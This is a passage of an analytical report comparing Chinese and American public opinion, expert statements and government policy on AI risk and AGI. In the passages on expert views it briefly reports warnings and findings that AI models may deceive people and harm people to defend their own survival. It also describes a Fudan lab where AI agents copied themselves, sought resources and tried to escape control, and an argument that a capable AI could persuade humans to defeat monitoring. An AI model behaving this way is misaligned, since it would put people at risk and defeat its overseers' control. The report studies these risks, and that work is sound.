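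| The same: richest quarter | 21% | 40% | 38% | 47% |

In China, 87% of respondents trusted AI but only 54% embraced its growing use, so at least 33% trusted it without being eager for more of it. Someone who looked only at the trust figure would probably overestimate how enthusiastic people in China are about AI.

The trust gap has widened. Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S* (2023) reported an earlier Edelman poll in which 72% of people in China and 32% of Americans trusted AI. Trust has since risen by 15 points in China but not in the United States.

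Some of the gap in trust in AI has little to do with AI, because people in China report high trust in most institutions. China scores 80 on Edelman's general index of trust in institutions for 2026, compared with 47 for the United States, 44 for both Germany and the UK, and 42 for France (Edelman, 2026). China therefore leads the United States by 33 points on this index and by 55 points on trust in AI. The two measures are built differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a general tendency to trust, or to report trust, could account for more than half of the gap on AI.

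### Support for regulation

The newest international polls provide very little evidence on whether people in China want more regulation than people in the West. A survey for Google asked roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries, not including China, to choose between advancing science through AI and protecting industries through regulation (Ipsos, 2026). China is also missing from Stanford HAI's table, based on Ipsos data, of how far people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Edelman asked people in the other four countries whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about generative AI, but did not ask this in China.

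The polls show that Americans want regulation but doubt that their government will do it well. Only 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries in Stanford HAI's table. Yet in a separate survey across all 50 states, 41% feared that federal regulation would not go far enough, while 27% feared that it would go too far. If the American and Chinese publics differ here, it may be in how much they trust the regulator rather than in whether they want one. Testing this would require asking people in China how much they trust their government to regulate AI, and they might not feel free to answer.

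### A small study of Germans and Chinese

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed far fewer people than most international polls, 52 from Germany and 60 from China, but in much more detail than the few broad questions those polls ask. Brauner and colleagues wrote 71 short scenarios about what AI might do or become in the next ten years, from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. Each person saw a random 15 and rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

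| Average rating | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +12 | +22 |
| Risk | +4 | +18 |
| Benefit | +22 | +7 |
| Overall value | +20 | −12 |

The difference in likelihood was small enough to be due to chance, but the other three were statistically significant, and the difference in overall value was by far the clearest. Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly each group's ratings of risk and benefit predicted its rating of a scenario's overall value. For the Chinese participants, risk and benefit counted about equally (coefficients of −0.46 and +0.48). For the Germans, benefit counted about twice as much as risk (+0.72 against −0.34). The Chinese participants saw less risk in these scenarios, but the risk they did see seems to have weighed at least as heavily in their judgement as risk did for the Germans.

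The Chinese half of the sample is too small and too unusual to support much more than that. Brauner and colleagues recruited through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the link to friends, colleagues and relatives. They asked about country of origin, so some of the Chinese participants may well have been living in Germany. More than two-thirds of the Chinese participants were women, but only two-fifths of the Germans were, and the Chinese group reported more years of education. Both groups also took a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI, and their results did not differ significantly.

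Results for single scenarios are even less reliable. Each of the 60 Chinese participants rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so only about a dozen people rated any one of them. With so few ratings and such varied answers, the margin of error on one scenario's average is roughly 30 points in either direction. Every Chinese participant who rated the scenario in which criminals misuse AI gave it the highest possible risk score, but that was only about a dozen people.

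### What could inflate the gap

Most respondents took these surveys online. Stanford HAI warns that online samples in emerging economies can contain too many young, urban and educated people. The KPMG and Melbourne researchers say the differences they found between countries remain after they control for age and education, but those controls would not remove differences between urban and rural respondents.

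Edelman's income figures give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Poorer people in China were more pessimistic than richer ones, so a panel with too few poor people would make the country look too hopeful. But even in the poorest quarter of Edelman's Chinese sample, only 36% expected to be left behind, compared with 47% in the richest quarter of its American sample. The poorest quarter of an online panel is probably better off than the poorest quarter of China, so the people missing from the panel could still explain the gap, but only if they were very different from those who answered.

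A second possible cause is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. If this tendency is more common in China, it would inflate every result based on agreement with a favourable statement, including the students' 80%. One of Edelman's results looks like a sign of it. Among respondents who trusted AI, 85% in China also agreed that generative AI "is being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with between 44% and 49% in the other four countries. Taken at face value, about three-quarters of the whole Chinese sample trusted AI and also felt it was being forced on them.

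These answers could be sincere. The Chinese government plans for AI to reach more than 70% of society by 2027, and people may welcome a technology that they also feel unable to avoid. The students were also willing to disagree with statements, as 64% rejected the idea that AI might threaten the human race. They had to disagree with the statement on cooperation to suggest that cooperation was needed, so a habit of agreeing would have lowered the 61%.

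The best check for a habit of agreeing is a question that makes people choose between two opposing statements, since nobody can agree with both. Edelman's question about being left behind took this form, and the gap was still large. Another such question was about business leaders, and 39% of people in China and 70% of Americans chose the statement that leaders are not fully honest with employees about job cuts. A habit of agreeing may well exaggerate the difference between the countries, but it cannot explain all of it.

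### Hidden opinions and list experiments

Preference falsification means stating a view other than one's own because stating the true one could have bad consequences. Corvino and Li acknowledge that they could not control for it. They promised anonymity but also collected WeChat IDs, and students' answers to the two most political questions, on regulation and on cooperation with the United States, were in line with government policy. On the other hand, when asked about AI's dangers, students most often chose surveillance first, which is not a safe answer in a country that has invested heavily in it. Corvino also recalled that the students he met seemed relaxed and mostly amused to be taking part, though he called this only an impression.

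Researchers can estimate how much people are hiding with a list experiment. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many of them he or she agrees with, without saying which. The other group sees the same four and a fifth, sensitive one, such as "AI will do more harm than good". The estimated share of people who agree with the sensitive statement is

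average count in the second group − average count in the first group.

If the averages are 2.4 and 2.1, about 30% agree with the statement, and nobody has had to say so individually. If only 10% agreed when asked directly, the 20-point difference would be an estimate of how many people conceal their view.

The method needs large samples. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, which is plausible for a list this short, 500 people in each group give a margin of error of

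1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 percentage points. A direct question to the same 1,000 people has a margin of about 3. A list experiment the size of the student survey could therefore detect widespread concealment, but not a modest amount. It also protects people imperfectly, since anyone who agrees with all five statements gives the answer away.

Corvino and Li, Edelman and Ipsos all asked about AI directly. Corvino and Li cite experiments by Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) on whether Chinese citizens hide opposition to the Communist Party. Opposing the Party is much more dangerous than doubting chatbots, so those experiments would be a poor guide to whether people hide doubts about AI. Concealment could explain the whole 47-point gap in the latest Ipsos poll only if more than half of the Chinese respondents who gave the optimistic answer were hiding their real opinion. That seems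 unlikely on a question about products and services, though more plausible on one about whether the government should regulate AI.

Censorship could also widen the gap by changing what people sincerely believe. According to the New York Times report quoted by New Savanna, posts about crashes involving self-driving cars attracted wide attention online before censors removed them, and state media compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. A list experiment would not correct for this, because people who have never read about the crashes are not hiding concerns about them. The official message is not purely optimistic, though, as Xi himself has warned that AI must not "spiral out of control". A 2019 study by Cui and Wu, cited by Brauner and colleagues, provides some evidence that the media have a one-sided effect. It found that people in China who used more media saw more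 benefits in AI, but neither more nor less risk.

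## What researchers and leaders say in public

Officials are more likely to hear the views of a scientist who testifies to a parliament or signs a petition than those of anonymous survey respondents. Public statements may also shape the survey results. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* suggests that how government and industry leaders talk about AI may be one reason people in China are more hopeful about it than Americans are.

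The two countries look more alike in these statements than in public opinion polls. Each has senior scientists who warn of catastrophe and prominent figures who think the danger is small or far off.

### A collection of statements from 2024

Wasil and Durgin collected only statements about AGI, extreme risks and international cooperation. For China, they searched in simplified characters, starting with the usual term for AGI (通用人工智能) and adding others they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the statements that had no English version. They prioritized officials, senior professors and others likely to advise the government. For the United States, they concentrated on policymakers and on testimony to bodies such as Congress.

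Some Chinese researchers have given stark warnings about AI. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared technology to nuclear materials in 2023 and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, Fang Binxing, whom many call the father of China's internet censorship system, wrote that AI systems might one day harm people to defend their own "right to survive".

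American statements raise similar concerns. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate in 2023 that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. Four senators worried more about misuse, such as terrorists using AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons.

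Wasil and Durgin also found that Chinese security standards for generative AI contain provisions with no counterpart in the American statements. The standards treat political content as a danger, including anything that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also instruct companies to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

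The two sides also meant different things by cooperation. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government supported an international institution under the United Nations and equal access to AI for all countries. A US Senate bill directed officials to form coalitions with "like-minded" countries, which probably did not include China.

A collection like this can show that a view exists, but not how common it is. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate over whether those risks were plausible. If 500 senior experts in each country spoke publicly about AI, and 250 warned of extinction in one country but only 15 in the other, ten quotations from each could look much the same. Wasil and Durgin say that their selection was subjective, and they describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as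 an "influential minority".

Their sources also overlap. All four Chinese academics they quote by name appear on one website, which Concordia AI runs. Other writers use the same site, so a Chinese warning that appears in two reports may be only one piece of evidence.

### The range of views in each country

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is among the most outspoken Chinese scientists. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used milder language, saying that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. In April 2026, Zeng told a panel hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

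These quotations come from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for Chinese support. *Promising Signals* also quotes Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In June 2025 Yao warned that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks".

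MIRI counts Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, among those worried about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. But it quotes only his complaint that international agreements on AI are fragmented and not effective enough, and many people who have never thought about human extinction would agree with that.

Other Chinese experts discuss AI safety mainly as a matter of foreign policy. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a set of essays from Tsinghua on AI in China and the United States. In one essay, Xiao Qian writes that the two countries should not neglect AI safety as a subject for cooperation. She notes that discussion before Trump's visit to Beijing had centred on tariffs, trade and semiconductors.

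Chinese figures who dismiss the danger are harder to find in English, partly because those who collect Chinese statements usually look for warnings. The best-known example is from 2019, when Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told Elon Musk in a public debate in Shanghai that he did not think AI was a threat. A more suspicious version of this view is now common, according to ZN.UA's *Чому Китай скептично ставиться до попереджень про ризик втрати контролю над ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. It reports that people in China may see warnings of an AI apocalypse as a clever way to hold back Chinese technology.

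Western experts disagree at least as sharply. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and in December 2024 he told the BBC that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous".

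*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026) reports Bengio's argument that serious danger requires three things at once: an AI with a goal its makers did not intend, enough ability to pursue it, and an environment that lets it act. Cybersecurity and human monitoring address the third condition. He thinks they will almost certainly fail if AI systems keep becoming more capable and nobody solves the problem of unintended goals, because a clever enough system could also persuade a person to help it.

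Bengio's view on this question is therefore much closer to Yao's than to LeCun's. These scientists' countries are a poor guide to their individual views, although country may still affect how many scientists hold each view.

### Two petitions

Petitions are easier to compare than speeches because everyone signs the same text. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it. Chinese signatories included Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin. Zeng had also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

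The second petition, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went much further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of the country's most senior computer scientists. Amodei and Altman, who head leading American laboratories, did not sign.

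Comparing the number of Chinese and American signatories would be misleading, because American organisations wrote both statements in English and circulated them first among people they knew. Scientists at Chinese state institutions may also hesitate to sign a foreign petition about national technology policy, even if they agree with it. The few who did sign are good evidence that some leading Chinese researchers hold this view, but the absence of other names is little evidence that the rest disagree.

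### Signs of shared worry in 2026

In June 2026 the journalist Will Knight attended a Beijing conference held by BAAI, a state-backed laboratory. His report for WIRED magazine is titled *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*. AI safety was a major theme of the conference, which included sessions on self-improving AI.

Stephen Casper, an American at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, best summed up the mood when he told the conference by video that almost everyone in AI agrees it "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment" (quoted in Bai, 2026, *USA e Cina si combattono su tutto, tranne che sul rischio IA*, an Italian summary of Knight's report). He meant a disaster that would turn the public against AI, much as the 1986 nuclear accident turned people against nuclear power. Someone can fear such a moment because people would get hurt or because it would stop progress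 in AI, and many of those at the conference probably had both reasons.

The Chinese researchers' own examples were mostly practical. Lin Yun, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, expects AI to help hackers more than defenders at first, and defenders more later. In a podcast for WIRED, Knight says that some Chinese researchers raised the possibility of AI trading systems causing a financial market crash. He also visited a laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai where a professor is testing whether AI agents will copy themselves to other computers, look for resources and try to escape control. The agents do so with a little nudging, and the professor wants to work with American researchers to prevent it.

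Knight thinks the Chinese researchers he met worry about "exactly the same thing" as Americans: hackers who misuse AI and systems that run amok. But he also found them less taken with AGI, and he considers a financial crash or a hacking spree a bigger concern than AI taking over. His account is good evidence that researchers in both countries worry about accidents and misuse, but weaker evidence that they both worry about extinction. It also covers only people who chose to attend a conference with safety on the programme.

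An unnamed source at a leading Chinese AI company told Knight that safety concerns were one reason the most advanced Chinese models were no longer being released openly. That may be true, but a company can also earn more from a model that competitors cannot download for free.

Western warnings also reach Chinese readers outside the laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes a study by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. The fellow collected 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. The essays included *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence.

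About 85% of the Chinese sources summarised Amodei's essay without taking a side. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of *AI 2027* drew nearly 200,000 views and discussions of Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000. AI Era, a popular WeChat account, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he supports restrictions on chip sales to China and had described the Communist Party as a path to an AI-enabled "totalitarian nightmare".

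Most Chinese readers would not have learned about that part. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, though it is a central theme of all four essays. Among sources covering Amodei's essay, 18% did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph naming the Party as a threat, and a recruitment firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The originals were freely available in China, so the fellow concludes that editors and contributors probably made these changes without instructions from the state.

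The study shows that people in China who follow AI have read the main Western arguments in a form that makes them easy to accept, but it does not show that they agreed. A neutral summary of a frightening essay attracts readers whether or not whoever wrote the summary is frightened, and even a million readers is a very small share of the Chinese public.

### Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with the most prominent Chinese statement of the year. He offered "four observations" on how the world should govern AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). MIRI quotes him as saying countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that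 AI always stays under human control.

Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* calls this Xi's most extensive statement on AI so far and describes its language on safety as strikingly extensive. Xi was also attending the conference in person for the first time. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had already raised the subject of safety in January 2025, when he warned that reckless competition between countries could turn AI into a "Pandora's box".

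Readers interpreted the speech differently. MIRI presents it as a warning that AI could escape human control. Sebastian Mallaby, speaking on *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models*, a podcast from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes it as a plan for China to become the world's top AI provider. He compares the plan to the Belt and Road Initiative, under which China finances infrastructure abroad.

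Both readings can be right, since a country that wants to sell AI to the world has good reason to promise that its AI will be safe. The measures Xi listed would also help against forged videos and hacking, so they do not show whether he takes the possibility of an uncontrollable superintelligence seriously. MIRI quotes no call from him for slower development, though it would have had strong reason to do so.

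The speech may matter most inside China. Sacks and Triolo argue that Xi's domestic reasons for attending were as important as his international ones. DigiChina's *Forum*, from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, explains that officials at the conference use careful language to signal policy, and that companies interpret these signals and may benefit from following them. *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, draws on Matt Sheehan, who has annotated the speech, to argue that a leader's speech gives everyone below him "something to cite". Ministry officials can now quote Xi whether they want faster adoption or money for safety testing.

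### The calls to slow down, and the replies

In September 2026 prominent people in American AI called for slower AI development, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and in an essay that Amodei published on 12 September. Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he proposed independent safety evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards among the leading developers, and more international cooperation. He said that he wanted to pace development, not stop it.

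In the essay, Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would need China's cooperation, but that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

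The Chinese replies came within two days. On Sunday the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. On Monday a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, about the essay, and he answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), which relays an American news report, says the ministry rebutted the calls for a slowdown and warned against "spreading panic" (散布恐慌), which is probably the same remark.

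News reports generally took this as China rejecting a slowdown. The ministry may well oppose one, but the sentence they quote does not mention the speed of development. Guo was responding to an essay that called on China to cooperate and on the United States to keep China behind. He could have objected to either request, or both.

His wording was not new, either. Zhao (2026), in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, reports that another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had said in June that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers. By contrast, *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* (2026) claims that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. A single report is weak evidence. China's response to a proposal that slows both countries and leaves out export controls would be a better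 test.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, gave a fuller account of the government's worries in an essay published the day after Amodei's. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that the essay does not mention human extinction. Chen's main concern was that people could use AI to damage social stability through forged videos, influence operations and "cognitive warfare". His next was cyberattacks that steal sensitive information. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to the Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Chen is responsible for counter-espionage and would be expected to stress foreign threats, so his essay is a poor guide to what China's science ministry or researchers think.

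Trump rejected the slowdown more clearly than China did. On the Sunday he said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day, when he made his "sick conspiracy" remark, he argued that slowing down could let China overtake the United States. A Chinese state newspaper, by contrast, thought the essay was a plan to hold China back. Neither objection depends on how dangerous AI is.

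### What speakers gain and lose

American executives who warn about AI also sell it. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that they often name China as the reason they cannot stop developing it, although the strongest pressure since ChatGPT seems to have come from one another. The industry has benefited from that argument before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a national commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt and including many industry insiders. In 2021, the commission warned that China's progress should concern all Americans. It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

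The warnings may still be true. One way to judge their sincerity is to consider whether the proposed policy would hurt the speaker's own company. Restricting chip exports to China would do Anthropic little harm, since it already restricts access to its products there, and would hinder its competitors. A slowdown would hurt Anthropic much more, particularly if others did not join. Amodei's call to slow down is therefore better evidence of sincere worry than his call to restrict chips, although a slowdown that bound every company would benefit those already ahead.

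Chinese experts face different pressures. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that experienced people generally avoid expressing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. They have more freedom when the leadership has not yet settled on a position. By this reasoning, Zeng's talk of extinction in 2023 is quite good evidence of what he believes, because he went well beyond what China's ambassador said at the same meeting. A Chinese scientist who calls for measures against loss of control today is repeating Xi's own words. Saying this is safer than it was three years ago, so it is weaker evidence of what the scientist believes.

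## Whether Chinese laboratories pursue general AI

Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead assumes that Chinese companies are trying to build the same thing as Anthropic. Researchers disagree about whether they are. Some think China wants to use AI across its economy while American companies pursue AGI. Others think the leading Chinese laboratories also want to build AGI and lack only the computing power.

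Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, made a full case for the first reading in The Wire China in September 2025. They argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. In their account, most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and they saw no sign of a huge state programme like the Manhattan Project.

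*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues the opposite, that the Party treats AGI as a top priority. It also argues that applications and frontier research support each other, since applications bring in money and public approval while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because heavy investment in either applications or AGI would fit it.

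Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, distinguishes between the government and the laboratories in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that everything depends on it. But many Chinese scientists and company founders name AGI as their goal. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, also separates three questions that may have different answers: whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether laboratories think it is feasible and close, and whether investors are funding it.

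### What the government has committed to

The government's main AI programme is "AI Plus". The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) calls for the adoption rate of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include phones, cars and home appliances with built-in AI, so China could meet both targets without coming close to AGI.

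Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a Davos panel that the document doesn't mention AGI or chips because the government puts more emphasis on spreading AI (Geopolitechs, *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*). He is right about the emphasis but wrong about chips, since the State Council explicitly supports "breakthrough innovation in AI chips" and work on very large computing clusters. Both would help a country build AGI, but also run ordinary cloud services.

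Jamestown counts AI Plus as evidence that AGI has become a state goal. But the passages it quotes are about AI agents, scientific models and companies organised around AI. It also relies on a June 2025 ministry meeting about "general large models", which are models not built for one industry, the kind most chatbots already run on.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, goes a little further. In Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to encourage several kinds of AI "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes this as the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a Politburo session in 2023. The plan also includes research on a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" and feasibility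 studies for very large computing clusters.

The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean AGI or general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan prefers the second in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments. Qian prefers the first, because the plan lists general-purpose large models separately. Qian's reading fits the text better, since the government is unlikely to promise to explore a path to something that Chinese companies already sell. But Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, omits the term. AGI therefore looks like a research direction without a deadline.

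Scientists may have helped to put AGI in the plan. Qian finds that the plan's wording closely follows what they had been saying about AGI. In 2024, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory described combining general and specialist models as a path to AGI, and the plan calls for the two to develop in parallel. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world. State policy also influences scientists, as state-backed laboratories present their AGI research as part of AI Plus.

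Local governments have used the term more freely. Jamestown reports that Beijing's city government backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 promised to explore "new paths" to AGI. In April 2025 Shanghai named five branches of AGI research, including robotics and brain-inspired systems. Anhui province ran a competition for applications of general AI among more than 300 project teams, and some winners could receive subsidies worth millions of dollars. Inner Mongolia held a similar competition, also for applications. This focus suggests that officials were giving a fashionable name to ordinary industrial policy. The Beijing institute is better evidence of an attempt to build AGI.

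State support for companies is also only modest evidence of an AGI programme. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, describes a proposed 20% advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and energy subsidies that have reportedly halved power costs for some data centres using Chinese AI chips. These measures reward independence from foreign hardware, whatever kind of model a company builds. DeepSeek may be an exception, as TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reports that a state-backed chip fund was due to help lead the company's first outside funding round.

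### What the laboratories say and build

DeepSeek has the clearest ambition. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told prospective investors in May 2026 that AGI was a primary goal and that he would not chase quick commercial returns, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances*. Founders have a reason to sound ambitious when they are raising money, so Liang's own investment is much stronger evidence than his statements. Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* reports that he put up 40% of the 50 billion yuan raised, so his share was about $3 billion.

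DeepSeek also appears to follow leading American AI models closely. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) report in The Information that Anthropic's Mythos model "spooked" the company and prompted it to raise money. Until then, DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's wealth.

Jamestown reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu is a clear exception to the apparent tendency of Chinese companies to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, wants to build a general "brain", give it hands and feet, and let it learn from the results of its actions. He said so shortly before the company sold shares to the public, so he also had a commercial motive.

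Other Chinese companies are less interested in AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names Liang and Wu as exceptions among developers who compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and connecting AI to physical machines. Qian cites Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who says China focuses on practical problems while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence.

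The scientists who do want AGI often mean something different from what American laboratories mean. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the main theory is that AGI will come from self-improvement through automated coding and research. Qian describes a slower kind of self-improvement that many Chinese researchers favour:

1. A model takes in images, sound and text.
2. A "world model" predicts how the surroundings will change if the system acts.
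3. A robot acts.
4. The result becomes training data, and the model updates itself.

There is no Chinese consensus on how to reach AGI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua expects AI to get there in three stages, interacting first with people, then with virtual worlds and finally with the physical world. The Beijing laboratory BAAI predicted that world models would become the main path to AGI in 2026. DeepSeek is concentrating on mathematics and coding, language, and models that handle several kinds of input, and shows no clear interest in robots. Andrew Yao thinks that large models will remain the foundation for whatever comes next. American companies, including Google DeepMind, are building world models too.

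Qian suspects that the chip shortage has made this slower route more attractive. China has an advantage if AGI depends on robots and factories, while the United States has one if it depends on automated coding. Qian's explanation is plausible, but Chinese researchers were interested in robots before the shortage. Zhang Bo pioneered robotics research in China in the 1980s, and Beijing's institute for general AI opened two years before the United States restricted chip sales. The restrictions may have strengthened a belief that some Chinese scientists already held.

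The terms laboratories use for their work are also a poor guide to what they are doing. MiniMax, a start-up that its Chinese peers widely regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days and fed records of its own work back into training. Qian considers both to be attempts at self-improving AI, though neither laboratory used the term. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are investing more in coding agents, which would be useful for building AGI but also sell well.

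Founders may have political reasons to say little. In July, Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round, days after comments attributed to Liang about competition with the United States spread widely online. The timing does not prove that the comments caused the pause, but other founders could easily conclude that they did.

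### How far behind China is

Chinese laboratories do not appear to be years behind, which makes their ambitions matter more now. As a rough indication, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined ranking, as of 10 March, according to *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) in the Chinese business publication Caixin Global. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and in August Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) described Chinese models as catching up with American ones.

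China's share of the top 28 shows that it has several strong developers, but not how far, in months or otherwise, the best of them is behind the best American one. People also measure the gap by comparing the best open-weight model with the best closed one, but this leaves out any Chinese model that its developer has kept private. Hacking tests are another measure, but they cover a single skill, and a laboratory could do badly on them and still be good at the coding that speeds up its own research.

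Test scores can also make a laboratory look more independent than it is if it used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, notes accusations that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai did this on a large scale. A company that relied on distillation could stay close behind the leaders but might struggle to overtake them, because it would then have no stronger model to copy.

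### Why chip controls make ambition hard to read

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it relaxed the policy for some chips in January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. One condition caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

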